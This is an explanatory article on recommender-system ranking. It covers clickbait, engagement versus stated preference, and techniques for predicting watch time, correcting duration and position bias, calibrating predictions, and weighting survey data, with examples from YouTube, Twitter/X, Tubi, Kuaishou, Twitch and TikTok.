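Clickbait loses its advantage over time if viewers learn from their disappointment, though impulsive viewers can keep falling for it. Suppose misleading thumbnails start with a CTR of 8%, and each week of disappointment cuts that rate by a tenth, while honest thumbnails stay at 5%. With 1,000 impressions a week for each type, the misleading thumbnails earn 152 clicks in the first two weeks and the honest ones earn 100, so a two-week test would favor the misleading ones by a wide margin. But their CTR drops below 5% in the sixth week, and by the end of the eleventh, the honest thumbnails have earned more clicks in total.

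Clickbait can also make viewers distrust thumbnails in general and click less on honest ones, so a creator who uses it bears only a small part of the harm.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, cites an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, less relevant. People first put more effort into refining their queries to finish the same task, which would look like success on a crude engagement measure. Then they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

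### Creators who adapt

The mechanisms so far take the catalogue as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model what happens when creators respond to the ranking. Two or more creators each make one item and choose how much quality and how much "gaming" to put into it. Gaming means clickbait or any other trick that raises engagement but makes the item worse for the user. In the simplest version,

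engagement = quality + gaming

cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming

utility to the user = quality − gaming ÷ t + α

Here γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so gaming takes less effort than quality. The user's tolerance for gaming is t, and α is the utility of an item made with no effort. The platform shows each user the most engaging item with a utility of at least 0, since the user would refuse anything worse. The creator of that item earns 1 and the other creators earn 0.

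Immorlica and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no creator could gain by changing only their own. In equilibrium, creators vary what they make at random, because a rival who knew exactly what a creator would make could beat it by adding slightly more.

If all users have t = 1 and α = 0, they will refuse an item with 0.5 of gaming unless it also has at least 0.5 of quality. No creator adds more quality than that, because gaming raises engagement with less effort. Quality and gaming therefore rise together, which Immorlica and colleagues prove is true whenever users share the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort. The best items have the most clickbait, so a lurid thumbnail would be poor evidence that a video is bad.

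Making gaming more expensive lowers the average quality of what people consume, because creators have to spend more of a limited budget on tricks. No creator will spend more than 1, the most that a user's attention can earn. With two creators in this example, the winning item has an average quality of 0.67 when gaming is free and 0.44 when gaming costs half as much as quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking metric, which would make it cheaper to game.

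Platforms should be slow to act on this result, because it depends on users and the platform knowing in advance which items are worth consuming. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and clickbait works because viewers can't judge an item until they have clicked.

The paper compares engagement ranking with two baselines: ranking by quality, which a real platform can't observe directly, and choosing at random among items with non-negative utility. If all users have the same tolerance and α (the utility of content made without effort) is positive, users are strictly worse off under engagement ranking than under random choice. Suppose α is 1 and adding tricks costs creators nothing. Under random choice, creators gain nothing from effort, so users get plain items with a utility of 1. Under engagement ranking, creators add tricks until utility falls to 0. If α is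 zero or negative, users get zero utility under both systems.

In a version of the model based on Kleinberg and colleagues' sessions, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two groups of users who differ in tolerance. Engagement ranking does better than random choice in a case where the groups' tolerances are fairly close, and worse in one where they are far apart.

Differences in users' tolerance can also hurt the platform. When users fall into many distinct groups, each creator targets one group and invests little in quality because it can win only a small share of users. Immorlica and colleagues prove that in some such cases ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement. This doesn't happen when users are identical.

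Survey data from 1,730 Twitter users showed a small correlation between quality, measured by a tweet's favourites, and attempts to game engagement, measured by the author's apparent anger. The correlation was 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is weak evidence that quality and gaming are linked, because favourites are themselves a form of engagement and anger may attract them directly.

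### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | What the data would show | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection on error | Top-ranked items get lower ratings than their scores predict, and the shortfall grows with the number of candidates | From the first day |
| Impulse | People click or stay, then say they would rather not have seen the item | From the first day, and again each time |
| Distrust | CTR falls on honest items too, and people visit less often | After weeks of exposure, and for some time after the bad items have gone |
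| Creator response | New uploads become more sensational, even in the feeds of people outside the experiment | Once creators notice what earns impressions |

Selection on error and impulse both appear immediately, but only the errors average out over many viewings. If someone clicks on celebrity gossip fifty times and rates it low nearly every time, random error is a poor explanation.

Creator response is the hardest to detect. An ordinary A/B test randomises viewers, and both groups draw on the same uploads, so any change in what creators make affects both groups and doesn't show up as a difference between them. To detect it, a platform would have to compare uploads before and after the ranking change, or apply the ranking change to only some creators or markets.

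In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the report of an earlier industry workshop, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) warn that correlating clicks with quality ratings is misleading when the system has already used both to choose the items. Imagine 400 items, 100 for each combination of high or low clickability and high or low quality, so that the two are unrelated. The system shows the 300 items that are high on at least one. Among these, half of the clickable items are high quality, and all of the less clickable ones are. An analyst would find that clickable items are worse, but only because of how the system selected them. Collecting ratings from a random sample of candidates, including those the system would have dropped, avoids this problem.

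### What people say they want on Twitter and X

The most direct evidence of a gap between engagement and stated preference comes from an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

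Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). But they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones. Twitter had found in its own A/B tests that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so the feed that people spend more time on is also the one whose political tweets they rate lower.

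The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger (0.47 SD), took more partisan positions (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD). Readers felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents after reading these tweets. They also felt all four emotions in the survey more strongly, including happiness.

On average, engagement ranking had a tiny positive effect on stated preference, so the study doesn't show that it lowered satisfaction in general. The harm was concentrated in one kind of content, and a platform that looked only at the average would have missed it. The study also didn't test a pure click objective, because Twitter was predicting ten types of engagement at around that time, including replies and retweets.

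Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one. Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common, and people's feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Ranking by stated preference may therefore make a feed calmer but also more one-sided.

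When several tweets had the same rating, the researchers broke the tie in favour of those without hostility instead of at random. This small change greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own political side. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

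A later study of the same platform, now called X, suggests that the gap depends on the type of engagement. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement, and used a language model to label the values in the posts available to them. The values in posts from accounts they followed matched their own reasonably well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with their own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

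Favourites and reposts correlated with people's values (0.22 to 0.41). Replies had almost no correlation with values for Republicans (0.06) and a slightly negative one for Democrats (−0.07). People often reply to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts. They haven't tested this loop experimentally, and the personal engagement data came from only 149 people and 961 actions. People may also hold a value without enjoying posts that express it. But if Epstein and colleagues are right, the system can narrow the gap between its rankings and people's values by changing which kinds of engagement it rewards, without abandoning engagement.

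The same gap appears in news. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they arranged themselves were less similar to the engagement-maximising feed than a random arrangement was.

### Demoting tabloid videos and clickbait

Surveys of this kind show that people click on things they say they don't want, but not whether satisfaction or usage declines later. The best evidence on that comes from platforms that changed their ranking and kept tracking the results.

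In 2015, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos appearing on homepages and began to demote them. It reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with ranking that didn't demote them. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group, who kept the old ranking. If both accounts describe the same test, a team that stopped at three weeks would have abandoned a change that later increased watch time.

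Learned trust would produce a dip followed by a recovery, but the pattern might also mean that the recommender needed time to find good replacements for the tabloid videos. Either way, YouTube's figures measure watch time, not satisfaction.

Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules. The rules against clickbait and "ad farms" mattered most. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the group was more active on most measures after one month, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years it was less active than other users, though the report gives no figure for the decline. The short-term effect also reversed when Facebook sent only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

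Reversals like these are unusual. The participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that short-run and long-run effects normally have the same sign, and that public reports exaggerate how often they differ because reversals make better stories. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the participants named changes to content quality and relevance as one of the main exceptions, and changes that allow more clickbait fall into that category. A rise in clicks therefore deserves much more suspicion when it follows the relaxing of a clickbait rule than when it comes from a faster-loading page.

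*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) used a field experiment to study a campaign on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. The campaign altered the ranking of at most one recommendation in 400, yet total usage rose by about 2% and night-time usage by nearly 15% during the week of the campaign. Some of the increase lasted for several weeks. One possible explanation for the late-night viewing, suggested by Kleinberg and colleagues' model, is that people stayed up longer than they wanted to. They may equally have found something they liked, and usage figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

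### The case for engagement

Most clicks aren't mistakes. YouTube still calls a click "a strong indication" that the viewer will find a video satisfying, and the selection-on-error formula shows why a noisy proxy is worth using. People use platforms much less when engagement predictions are removed from the ranking. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed, and over three months their time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Several companies told Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that such users also came back less often, and that the effect persisted for months or years. Returning to an app is more deliberate than clicking on a thumbnail, so this is some evidence that people value what engagement ranking finds for them.

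The comparison between normal and chronological feeds is confounded because the normal feeds also included quality rules. Those rules probably explain why the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70% larger in chronological feeds on Facebook and 20% larger on Instagram. The experiments show that the whole ranking system beats no ranking, but they can't show that clicks should have the largest weight in it.

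The companies also disagree about whether bad content is unusually engaging. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average, and points out that flat-earth videos get relatively few views. Both companies have an interest in the answer, so their claims may be biased, but both could be right, since the platforms and the content differ. Even if YouTube is right about the average, a small group of viewers could still find borderline videos very engaging.

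Demotion may also reduce engagement less than platforms fear. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter in which moving politically hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

Stated preferences also contain errors. People may give the answer that sounds respectable, and they answer differently when the question changes from "Do you like this post?" to "Is this post good for the world?" They may also struggle to describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who were interviewed about their preferences chose the resulting feed over a baseline 48% of the time, and the baseline 29% of the time. Those who specified their preferences by hand did not significantly prefer the resulting feed to the baseline. A platform that asked badly could conclude that people don't know what they want, even if a better interview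 would have helped them describe it.

Even with a perfect measure of satisfaction, a platform would have to make some decisions itself. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but it demotes such videos.

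## Predicting clicks and watch time

Prediction errors can change the trade-off that a ranking score was meant to set. Suppose the score is expected minutes plus 5 times the chance of a like. Video X has 0.40 expected minutes and a 2% chance of a like, so it scores 0.50. Video Y has 0.30 expected minutes and a 5% chance, so it scores 0.55 and ranks first. If the model predicts only half the true rate of likes, X scores 0.45 and Y scores 0.425, so X ranks first.

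Halving the weight on likes would have had the same effect, so engineers who tune weights by experiment may correct this kind of error without noticing it. They can't correct an uneven error this way. If the model overestimates watch time only for long videos, no single weight on watch time is right for both long and short ones.

### One model for several behaviours

The model learns from logs. Each impression becomes a training example, with features (the video's topic and channel, the person's history, the device, the time of day) and labels that record what the person did. The model predicts a probability for yes-or-no behaviours such as clicks and likes, and an amount for watch time.

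If each behaviour had its own model, the models for rare behaviours would have very little training data. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (Gu, Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that clicks are nearly 90 times as common as follows on Twitch, a live-streaming service. At a click-through rate of 5%, a million impressions would produce 50,000 clicks but only about 560 follows.

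A multi-task model avoids this problem by sharing most of its layers across predictions. The shared layers turn the features into a list of numbers that summarises the match between person and video. A small output network for each behaviour then turns that summary into a prediction. Training reduces the combined error on all behaviours, so clicks also help train the layers that the follow prediction uses.

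Sharing can also do harm, because different behaviours may need different summaries. A shocking title makes a click more likely and a like less likely, and if the shared layers adapt mainly to the plentiful clicks, the like prediction suffers. YouTube's answer in 2019 was the multi-gate mixture-of-experts (MMoE), which Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, applied to the list of videos beside the one playing. MMoE puts several parallel networks, known as experts, above a shared layer and gives each behaviour its own gate, a set of positive shares that add up to 1:

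summary for behaviour k = gate₁ × expert₁ + … + gateₙ × expertₙ

Suppose three experts output 2, 0 and −1 for some video (a real expert outputs a long list of numbers). A click gate with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a weighted sum of 1.3, while a like gate with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives −0.5. The model computes new weights for each input, so the mixture can differ between a music video and a lecture.

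YouTube compared MMoE with ordinary shared layers in live experiments. It measured engagement by time spent watching recommended videos and satisfaction by survey ratings. All changes are relative to the smaller shared-layer model.

| Model | Multiplications per prediction | Engagement | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared layers, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| MMoE, 4 experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
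| MMoE, 8 experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

MMoE outperformed the shared-layer model at both sizes. But size alone accounts for 1.89 of the larger MMoE's 3.07-point gain in satisfaction, and the larger shared-layer model beat the smaller MMoE on satisfaction. A team with spare computing power might get much of the benefit from a larger shared-layer model, without the experts.

In about 20% of training runs, the gates collapsed, leaving most experts unused. Zhao, Hong and colleagues fixed this by randomly switching off experts 10% of the time during training. In the finished model, predictions of satisfaction behaviours relied mostly on a small subset of the experts.

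Later designs separate the behaviours further. Progressive layered extraction (PLE) reserves some parameters for each behaviour, and HoME arranges its experts in a hierarchy. *Zero-shot Cross-domain Knowledge distillation* describes using YouTube's multi-task rankers to train the rankers of a music app with far less traffic. MMoE is still in use. Twitch adopted it in 2026, with results that cast some doubt on how much the choice of architecture matters.

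### Watch time from weighted clicks

One way to predict watch time per impression is to multiply predicted CTR by predicted watch time per click. The errors compound, so if both predictions are 10% too high, the product is 21% too high. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a modified click model that predicts watch time per impression directly.

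The click model is a logistic regression on top of a neural network. It sets the odds of a click, p ÷ (1 − p), equal to eˢ, where p is the probability of a click and s is the network's output. The modification is to weight each click in training by the minutes watched, and each impression without a click by 1.

Take N impressions that look identical to the model. Suppose k of them led to clicks, with T minutes of watching in total. The training loss for these impressions is

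loss = −T × ln p − (N − k) × ln(1 − p)

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so T ÷ p = (N − k) ÷ (1 − p), and therefore

learned odds = T ÷ (N − k) = (T ÷ N) ÷ (1 − k ÷ N)

T ÷ N is the watch time per impression and k ÷ N is the CTR, so the odds equal the watch time per impression divided by (1 − CTR). When few people click, 1 − CTR is close to 1, and the odds are close to the watch time per impression. The system therefore ranks videos using eˢ as the predicted watch time per impression in minutes.

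Bicycle thumbnail A had 40 clicks and 200 minutes of watch time from 1,000 impressions, so the learned odds are 200 ÷ 960 = 0.208, about 4% above the true value of 0.200 minutes per impression. Thumbnail C had 80 clicks and 240 minutes from 1,000 impressions, so its learned odds are 240 ÷ 920 = 0.261, about 9% above the true 0.240.

So the approximation favours items with a high CTR, and it can reverse the order of two items with similar expected watch time. A video with a CTR of 4% and 6 minutes per click averages 0.240 minutes per impression. One with a CTR of 10% and 2.3 minutes per click averages 0.230. The learned odds are 0.250 for the first video and 0.256 for the second, so the second ranks higher despite its lower watch time per impression.

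The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* works through the method and tests it on simulated data. With a click probability of 0.1%, the model's learned value matched the true average of 0.0582. With a click probability of 50%, the learned value was 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3, as expected from the formula.

An exact fix is to add every clicked impression to the training data a second time, as a non-click with a weight of 1. The second term of the loss then becomes N × ln(1 − p), and the odds are T ÷ N whatever the CTR.

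The method works better for a page of thumbnails than for a full-screen feed, where videos play automatically and there are no unclicked impressions to serve as negatives. Some feeds instead count a view above some length as a click, but such views must be rare for the same approximation to hold.

### Tubi's alternative

In *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*, Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025) dropped the click model and predicted minutes watched directly. They work at Tubi, a streaming service that earns money from advertising and so has a direct interest in viewing time.

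Most impressions on Tubi lead to no watching, and the rest lead to widely varying amounts. Insurance claims follow the same pattern, since most policyholders claim nothing in a year and a few claim a lot. Insurers often model claims with the Tweedie distribution, which describes the sum of a random number of random positive amounts. That number can be zero, which accounts for the impressions with no watching. The variance is proportional to μᵖ, where μ is the mean and p is now a parameter between 1 and 2, not a probability. Tubi chose p = 1.5 because it fit its viewing data best, though the fit still failed a formal test.

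With p = 1.5, an impression with y minutes of watching and a prediction of μ adds this much to the loss:

loss = 2y ÷ √μ + 2√μ

The loss summed over N similar impressions with T total minutes of watch time is smallest when μ = T ÷ N. For thumbnail A, this gives exactly 0.2 minutes without any assumption about the CTR.

The same prediction minimizes both squared error and the Tweedie loss, but squared error lets the longest viewings dominate training. The Tweedie loss gives less weight to errors where the average is larger, because larger errors are expected there. A one-minute error on a title that averages 0.4 minutes per impression produces a gradient with respect to the prediction that is an eighth as large as the same error on a title that averages 0.1 minutes.

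In a simulation with 10,000 users and 1,000 titles, the Tweedie model produced 10% more watch time than squared error and 21% more than clicks weighted by watch time. The 21% may overstate the Tweedie model's advantage, because the printed formula for the weighted model multiplies the whole loss by watch time. Impressions without a click therefore get a weight of zero, so a model trained that way would learn nothing from them. Covington, Adams and Sargin gave those impressions a weight of one.

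The live test is better evidence because it compared the Tweedie model with Tubi's best existing ranker, which also weighted clicks by viewing time. Over one week, the Tweedie model raised viewing time by 0.15% and revenue by 0.4%, but lowered conversion, the share of users who watched for more than five minutes during the test, by 0.17%. Zheng and colleagues consider that drop acceptable for a company that sells advertising, and they note that the two metrics usually move together.

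Part of the explanation may be that the old loss overrated clickable titles by the factor worked out above. But that factor is small at a CTR of a few per cent, and the two losses also differ in how strongly they respond to long viewings. Whatever the explanation, the team shifted the trade-off between attracting viewers and keeping them by changing only the loss function. A week is too short to find out whether the people who no longer reached five minutes would come back.

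### Long videos collect minutes

Ranking videos by predicted watch time favours long ones whatever their quality, even if the predictions are perfect, because viewers can spend more minutes on them. Engineers call this duration bias.

Duration bias can grow over time. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) found in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* that impressions on Kuaishou shifted towards longer videos over 11 months as the system optimised for watch time. Longer videos then supplied more of the training data, so the model learned more about them and less about short ones. Weighting training examples by watch time adds to this, because a ten-minute view counts ten times as much as a one-minute view.

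An obvious correction is the watch ratio, also called the completion ratio, but it tends to overcorrect because few people finish long videos. In *Beyond Views*, Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2018) studied 5.3 million YouTube videos and found that length alone explained more than 58% of the variation in the average percentage watched. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) notes that a yes-or-no label based on the share watched also favours shorter videos. If a view counts as a success once someone has watched half the video, a 30-second clip needs 15 seconds of viewing and a ten-minute video needs five minutes.

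It is better to compare each view with other views of videos of similar length. Suppose ten recent views of clips lasting about 30 seconds ran for 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 16, 20, 25, 30 and 30 seconds. Ten views of videos lasting about five minutes ran for 3, 6, 10, 20, 45, 70, 100, 150, 180 and 290 seconds. A view's rank in the table is the share of views in its group that ran no longer than it did.

| View | Watch time | Watch ratio | Rank among similar lengths |
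| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-second clip | 20 s | 67% | 0.7 |
| Five-minute video, abandoned | 45 s | 15% | 0.5 |
| Five-minute video, mostly watched | 180 s | 60% | 0.9 |

Only the rank avoids two mistakes. Watch time places the abandoned video above the clip, and the watch ratio places the clip first, even though three minutes is an unusually long time to watch a five-minute video.

Wu, Rizoiu and Xie ranked whole videos in this way. A fighting show of 3 hours 49 minutes had an average watch percentage of 19%, which put it ahead of 99% of videos of similar length. A five-minute video that taught toddlers their colours averaged 21%, but that put it ahead of only 7% in its own length group. Some evidence suggests that the rank tracks quality, since 44 of 63 videos of songs from the 2016 Billboard Hot 100 ranked ahead of more than 90% of videos of similar length, although chart success is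 partly a measure of popularity.

Kuaishou's method, Duration-Deconfounded Quantile-based prediction (D2Q), applies the idea to individual views:

1. Sort the training views by video length and cut them into groups of equal size.
2. Replace each watch time with its rank within its group.
3. Train one model on all the groups to predict the rank.
4. When ranking a new video, convert the predicted rank back into seconds, using the watch times in that video's group.

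Adding more groups improves accuracy at first because the comparisons are closer, but accuracy falls again once each group holds too few views.

In step 4 of the example, a predicted rank of 0.7 for the clip converts to 20 seconds and a predicted rank of 0.5 for the longer video converts to 45, so a system that sorts by predicted seconds still puts the mediocre long video first. Zhan and colleagues intend this, because they regard the extra minutes a long video collects as a real effect and want to remove only the distortion from showing long videos more often. Kuaishou launched D2Q across its app and reports more accurate predictions and more viewing. Designers who want a clip to compete with a long video on equal terms can use the predicted rank in the ranking score and skip step 4.

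Doing so assumes that long and short videos are equally good on average. If creators have padded most of the ten-minute videos on a platform, a mildly padded one will rank high among them. Rank also doesn't show how long someone would have kept watching if the video had not ended. *DADF* (2026), a framework for correcting watch-time predictions, cites a 2024 method based on estimating this "counterfactual watch time".

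### Position bias

People click more on items near the top of a list. A model that doesn't account for this overestimates the appeal of videos that started near the top, so it keeps ranking them there.

Zhao, Hong and colleagues used a small side network to account for position. During training, this network receives the position and device type, and its output is added to the main model's. When the system ranks new candidates, it treats the position as missing, so the ranking depends only on the main model's estimate of each video's appeal.

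Suppose one video has a CTR of 8% in first place and another has 5% in fifth place. Suppose also that first place doubles the odds of a click compared with fifth. The first video's odds are 0.08 ÷ 0.92 = 0.087. Halving them gives 0.043, which is a CTR of 4.2% in fifth place, so the second video is more appealing at 5%.

In YouTube's live test, the side network raised engagement by 0.24%. Feeding the position into the main model as a feature lowered engagement by 0.07%. An adversarial method, which trained the main model so that nobody could infer the position from it, raised engagement by only 0.01%. Huawei's PAL also uses a separate network for position, but it multiplies two probabilities, whereas YouTube adds two outputs, as Machine Learning Frontiers explains.

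These corrections have to separate the effect of position from the effect of quality, which is hard because the top video tends to be both more visible and better. If the side network attributes some of the effect of quality to position, the model will underrate good videos that have always ranked high. Showing a small share of lists in random order would measure the effect of position directly, but the people who see them would get worse recommendations, which YouTube avoided.

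### Calibration

A prediction is calibrated if the event happens as often as the model predicts. For example, 5% of impressions with a predicted CTR of 5% should lead to clicks. Calibration hardly matters if the system sorts by a single prediction, because doubling every prediction leaves the order unchanged. But when the system adds predictions together, as in the example of X and Y, a miscalibrated one has too much or too little influence.

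Because clicks are rare, engineers often discard most of the unclicked impressions from the training data to save computing time. This is a common source of miscalibration. Suppose 1,000 impressions led to 50 clicks, and the training set keeps all 50 but only 95 of the 950 others. The model learns a click rate of 50 ÷ 145 = 34%. Because the training set kept one in ten non-clicks, dividing the learned odds by 10 brings the prediction back to 5%. A click model weighted by watch time needs the same correction.

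To check calibration, engineers sort impressions into bands by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each band with the observed rate. If the two differ, they can fit a curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed rates. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

The check needs repeating for separate groups. A model might predict 5% for everyone when subscribers click 8% of the time and other viewers 2%. If each group gets half the impressions, the average prediction is correct even though the prediction is wrong for both groups. A curve fitted to the overall rates can't fix this, because it adjusts equal predictions equally. Video length, device and account age are sensible groupings to start with, since the biases described above often vary with them.

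### Signals that arrive late

A click happens within seconds, but a viewer may watch a Twitch channel several times over a few weeks before following it. If engineers label the first impression the same day, they record a failure for a viewer who later follows the channel. If they wait a month, the model learns from month-old data on what people like.

Twitch predicts five behaviours: watching for a short time, watching for much longer, chatting, following and spending money. Gu and colleagues kept immediate labels for both kinds of watching. For the other three, they counted an impression as a success if the viewer took the action on the channel shown within 14 days. This gave about 12 times as many positive examples of chatting as same-day labels did, compared with nine times as many for a seven-day window.

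They chose a 14-day window after testing windows of up to 35 days. Longer windows made the ranking better at finding channels on which frequent viewers would spend money, but worse at finding channels those viewers would watch for a long time. A long window also credits an impression with actions that had little to do with it.

Their main finding is that predicting short watches in a separate model gave better rankings for long watches than predicting all five behaviours in one model. They measured ranking quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the channels people acted on are near the top of the list. The old model predicted only short watches and scored 0.2459 for long watches. A single model for all five behaviours scored between 0.2347 and 0.2355, whether it used plain shared layers, MMoE or the core of PLE. With one model for short watches and another for the other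 four behaviours, all three designs scored about 0.246.

Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to short watches, which are so much more common than follows or spending that they dominate the training of any layers they share. The separated versions also used different weights for newer and frequent viewers, which the single models did not, but in another comparison those weights added only 0.0005.

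Twitch then ran three A/B tests of 14 days each, with the winner of each serving as the baseline for the next.

| Change | Daily active viewers | Long watches | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models for fresh and delayed signals | +0.09% | +0.16% | Revenue per frequent viewer +0.56% |
| Different weights for newer and frequent viewers | +0.03% (not significant) | +0.07% (not significant) | Daily active viewers among newer or infrequent viewers +0.15% |
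| One MMoE model in place of the separate delayed models | +0.08% | +0.10% | Follows +0.27% |

The first test changed several things at once. The baseline predicted short watches and used a rule of thumb for revenue, so the gain may come from predicting more behaviours, waiting 14 days for the labels, or keeping the models separate. Only the offline comparison isolates the effect of keeping them separate.

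The third change also cut the parameters for these predictions by 42%, from 26.7 million to 15.5 million. Plain shared layers, tested at the same time, raised daily active viewers by 0.06%, which was not statistically significant. Gu and colleagues conclude that MMoE is the stronger design, but a difference between 0.08% and 0.06% is weak evidence for that. Both versions kept the short-watch prediction in a separate model, and a team with limited time would do better to copy that decision first.

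## Asking viewers and predicting their answers

A model can predict a survey answer in much the same way as it predicts a like. The trouble is getting enough answers to learn from, since likes arrive in the logs unprompted and a survey interrupts someone's viewing. A platform that wants satisfaction in its ranking score has to do the following:

1. Choose one short question about a single video.
2. Ask it after a random sample of impressions, including videos that people skipped.
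3. Give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom answer.
4. Train a model to predict the answer for any person and any video.
5. Keep some answers out of the training data and check the predictions against them.
6. Add the prediction to the ranking score.

### Valued watch time

YouTube asks people to rate a video from one to five stars, then asks why they gave a high or low rating. It counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five stars. A model trained on these ratings predicts how everyone else would have rated what they watched, and YouTube holds back some real ratings to monitor the model's accuracy.

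YouTube gives no formula for combining the ratings with the minutes. Valued watch time is the time watched by people who would give the video four or five stars. Multiplying total watch time by the share of such viewers underestimates it when they stay longer than the others. Suppose five people watch a video for 8 minutes and give it five stars, while five others leave after 2 minutes and give it two. Valued watch time is 40 of the 50 minutes, but multiplying 50 by one half gives 25. A model can avoid this error by predicting valued minutes directly, with every low-rated view counted as zero, but it can then train only on views that have a rating.

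The cut-off at four stars also throws information away, since a view rated three stars counts for nothing, just like one the viewer hated. Because the unit is still minutes, a long video rated four stars easily outscores a short one rated five.

### Few answers, from unusual people

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports that Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a response. A million views therefore yield about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

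In an ordinary multi-task model, so few answers would barely affect the shared layers. Kuaishou's engineers added a small set of parameters that only survey answers can change, so the much larger volume of behavioural data cannot overwrite them. The main model uses the output of these parameters, but the survey task cannot change the main model's own layers. A further training term uses pairs of videos with different survey answers to train the main model to rank the one with the better answer higher. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both.

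Detecting changes this small takes a very large number of views. If 60% of answers were "satisfied" to begin with, a relative rise of 0.93% would bring the share to 60.56%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 120,000 answers in each group, which means at least 1.2 billion views per group at Kuaishou's response rate.

Kuaishou also surveys only people who have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Someone who swipes away after two seconds never gets the question, so the model has to extrapolate to videos that people strongly dislike.

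Sending questionnaires to a random sample of users doesn't produce a random sample of answers. Suppose a platform sends 10,000 questionnaires to keen users, of whom 10% answer, and 10,000 to reluctant users, of whom 1% answer. Among those who answer, 80% of the keen users and 40% of the reluctant users are satisfied.

| Group | Answers | Satisfied | Weight per answer | Weighted answers | Weighted satisfied |
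| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keen | 1,000 | 800 | 10 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Reluctant | 100 | 40 | 100 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Among the people who answered, 76% are satisfied. Weighting each answer by 1 divided by the probability of answering gives 12,000 ÷ 20,000 = 60%, which is right if the people who answered are typical of their group. The weighted estimate is less precise because a hundred people carry half the weight, so the 1,100 answers are about as informative as 364 equally weighted ones.

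TikTok uses this method. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict whether a person would submit a survey, and used its predictions to weight the answers for a second model. One of the first model's most important inputs was the number of surveys the person had submitted before. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the satisfaction survey, AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of respondents least likely to answer.

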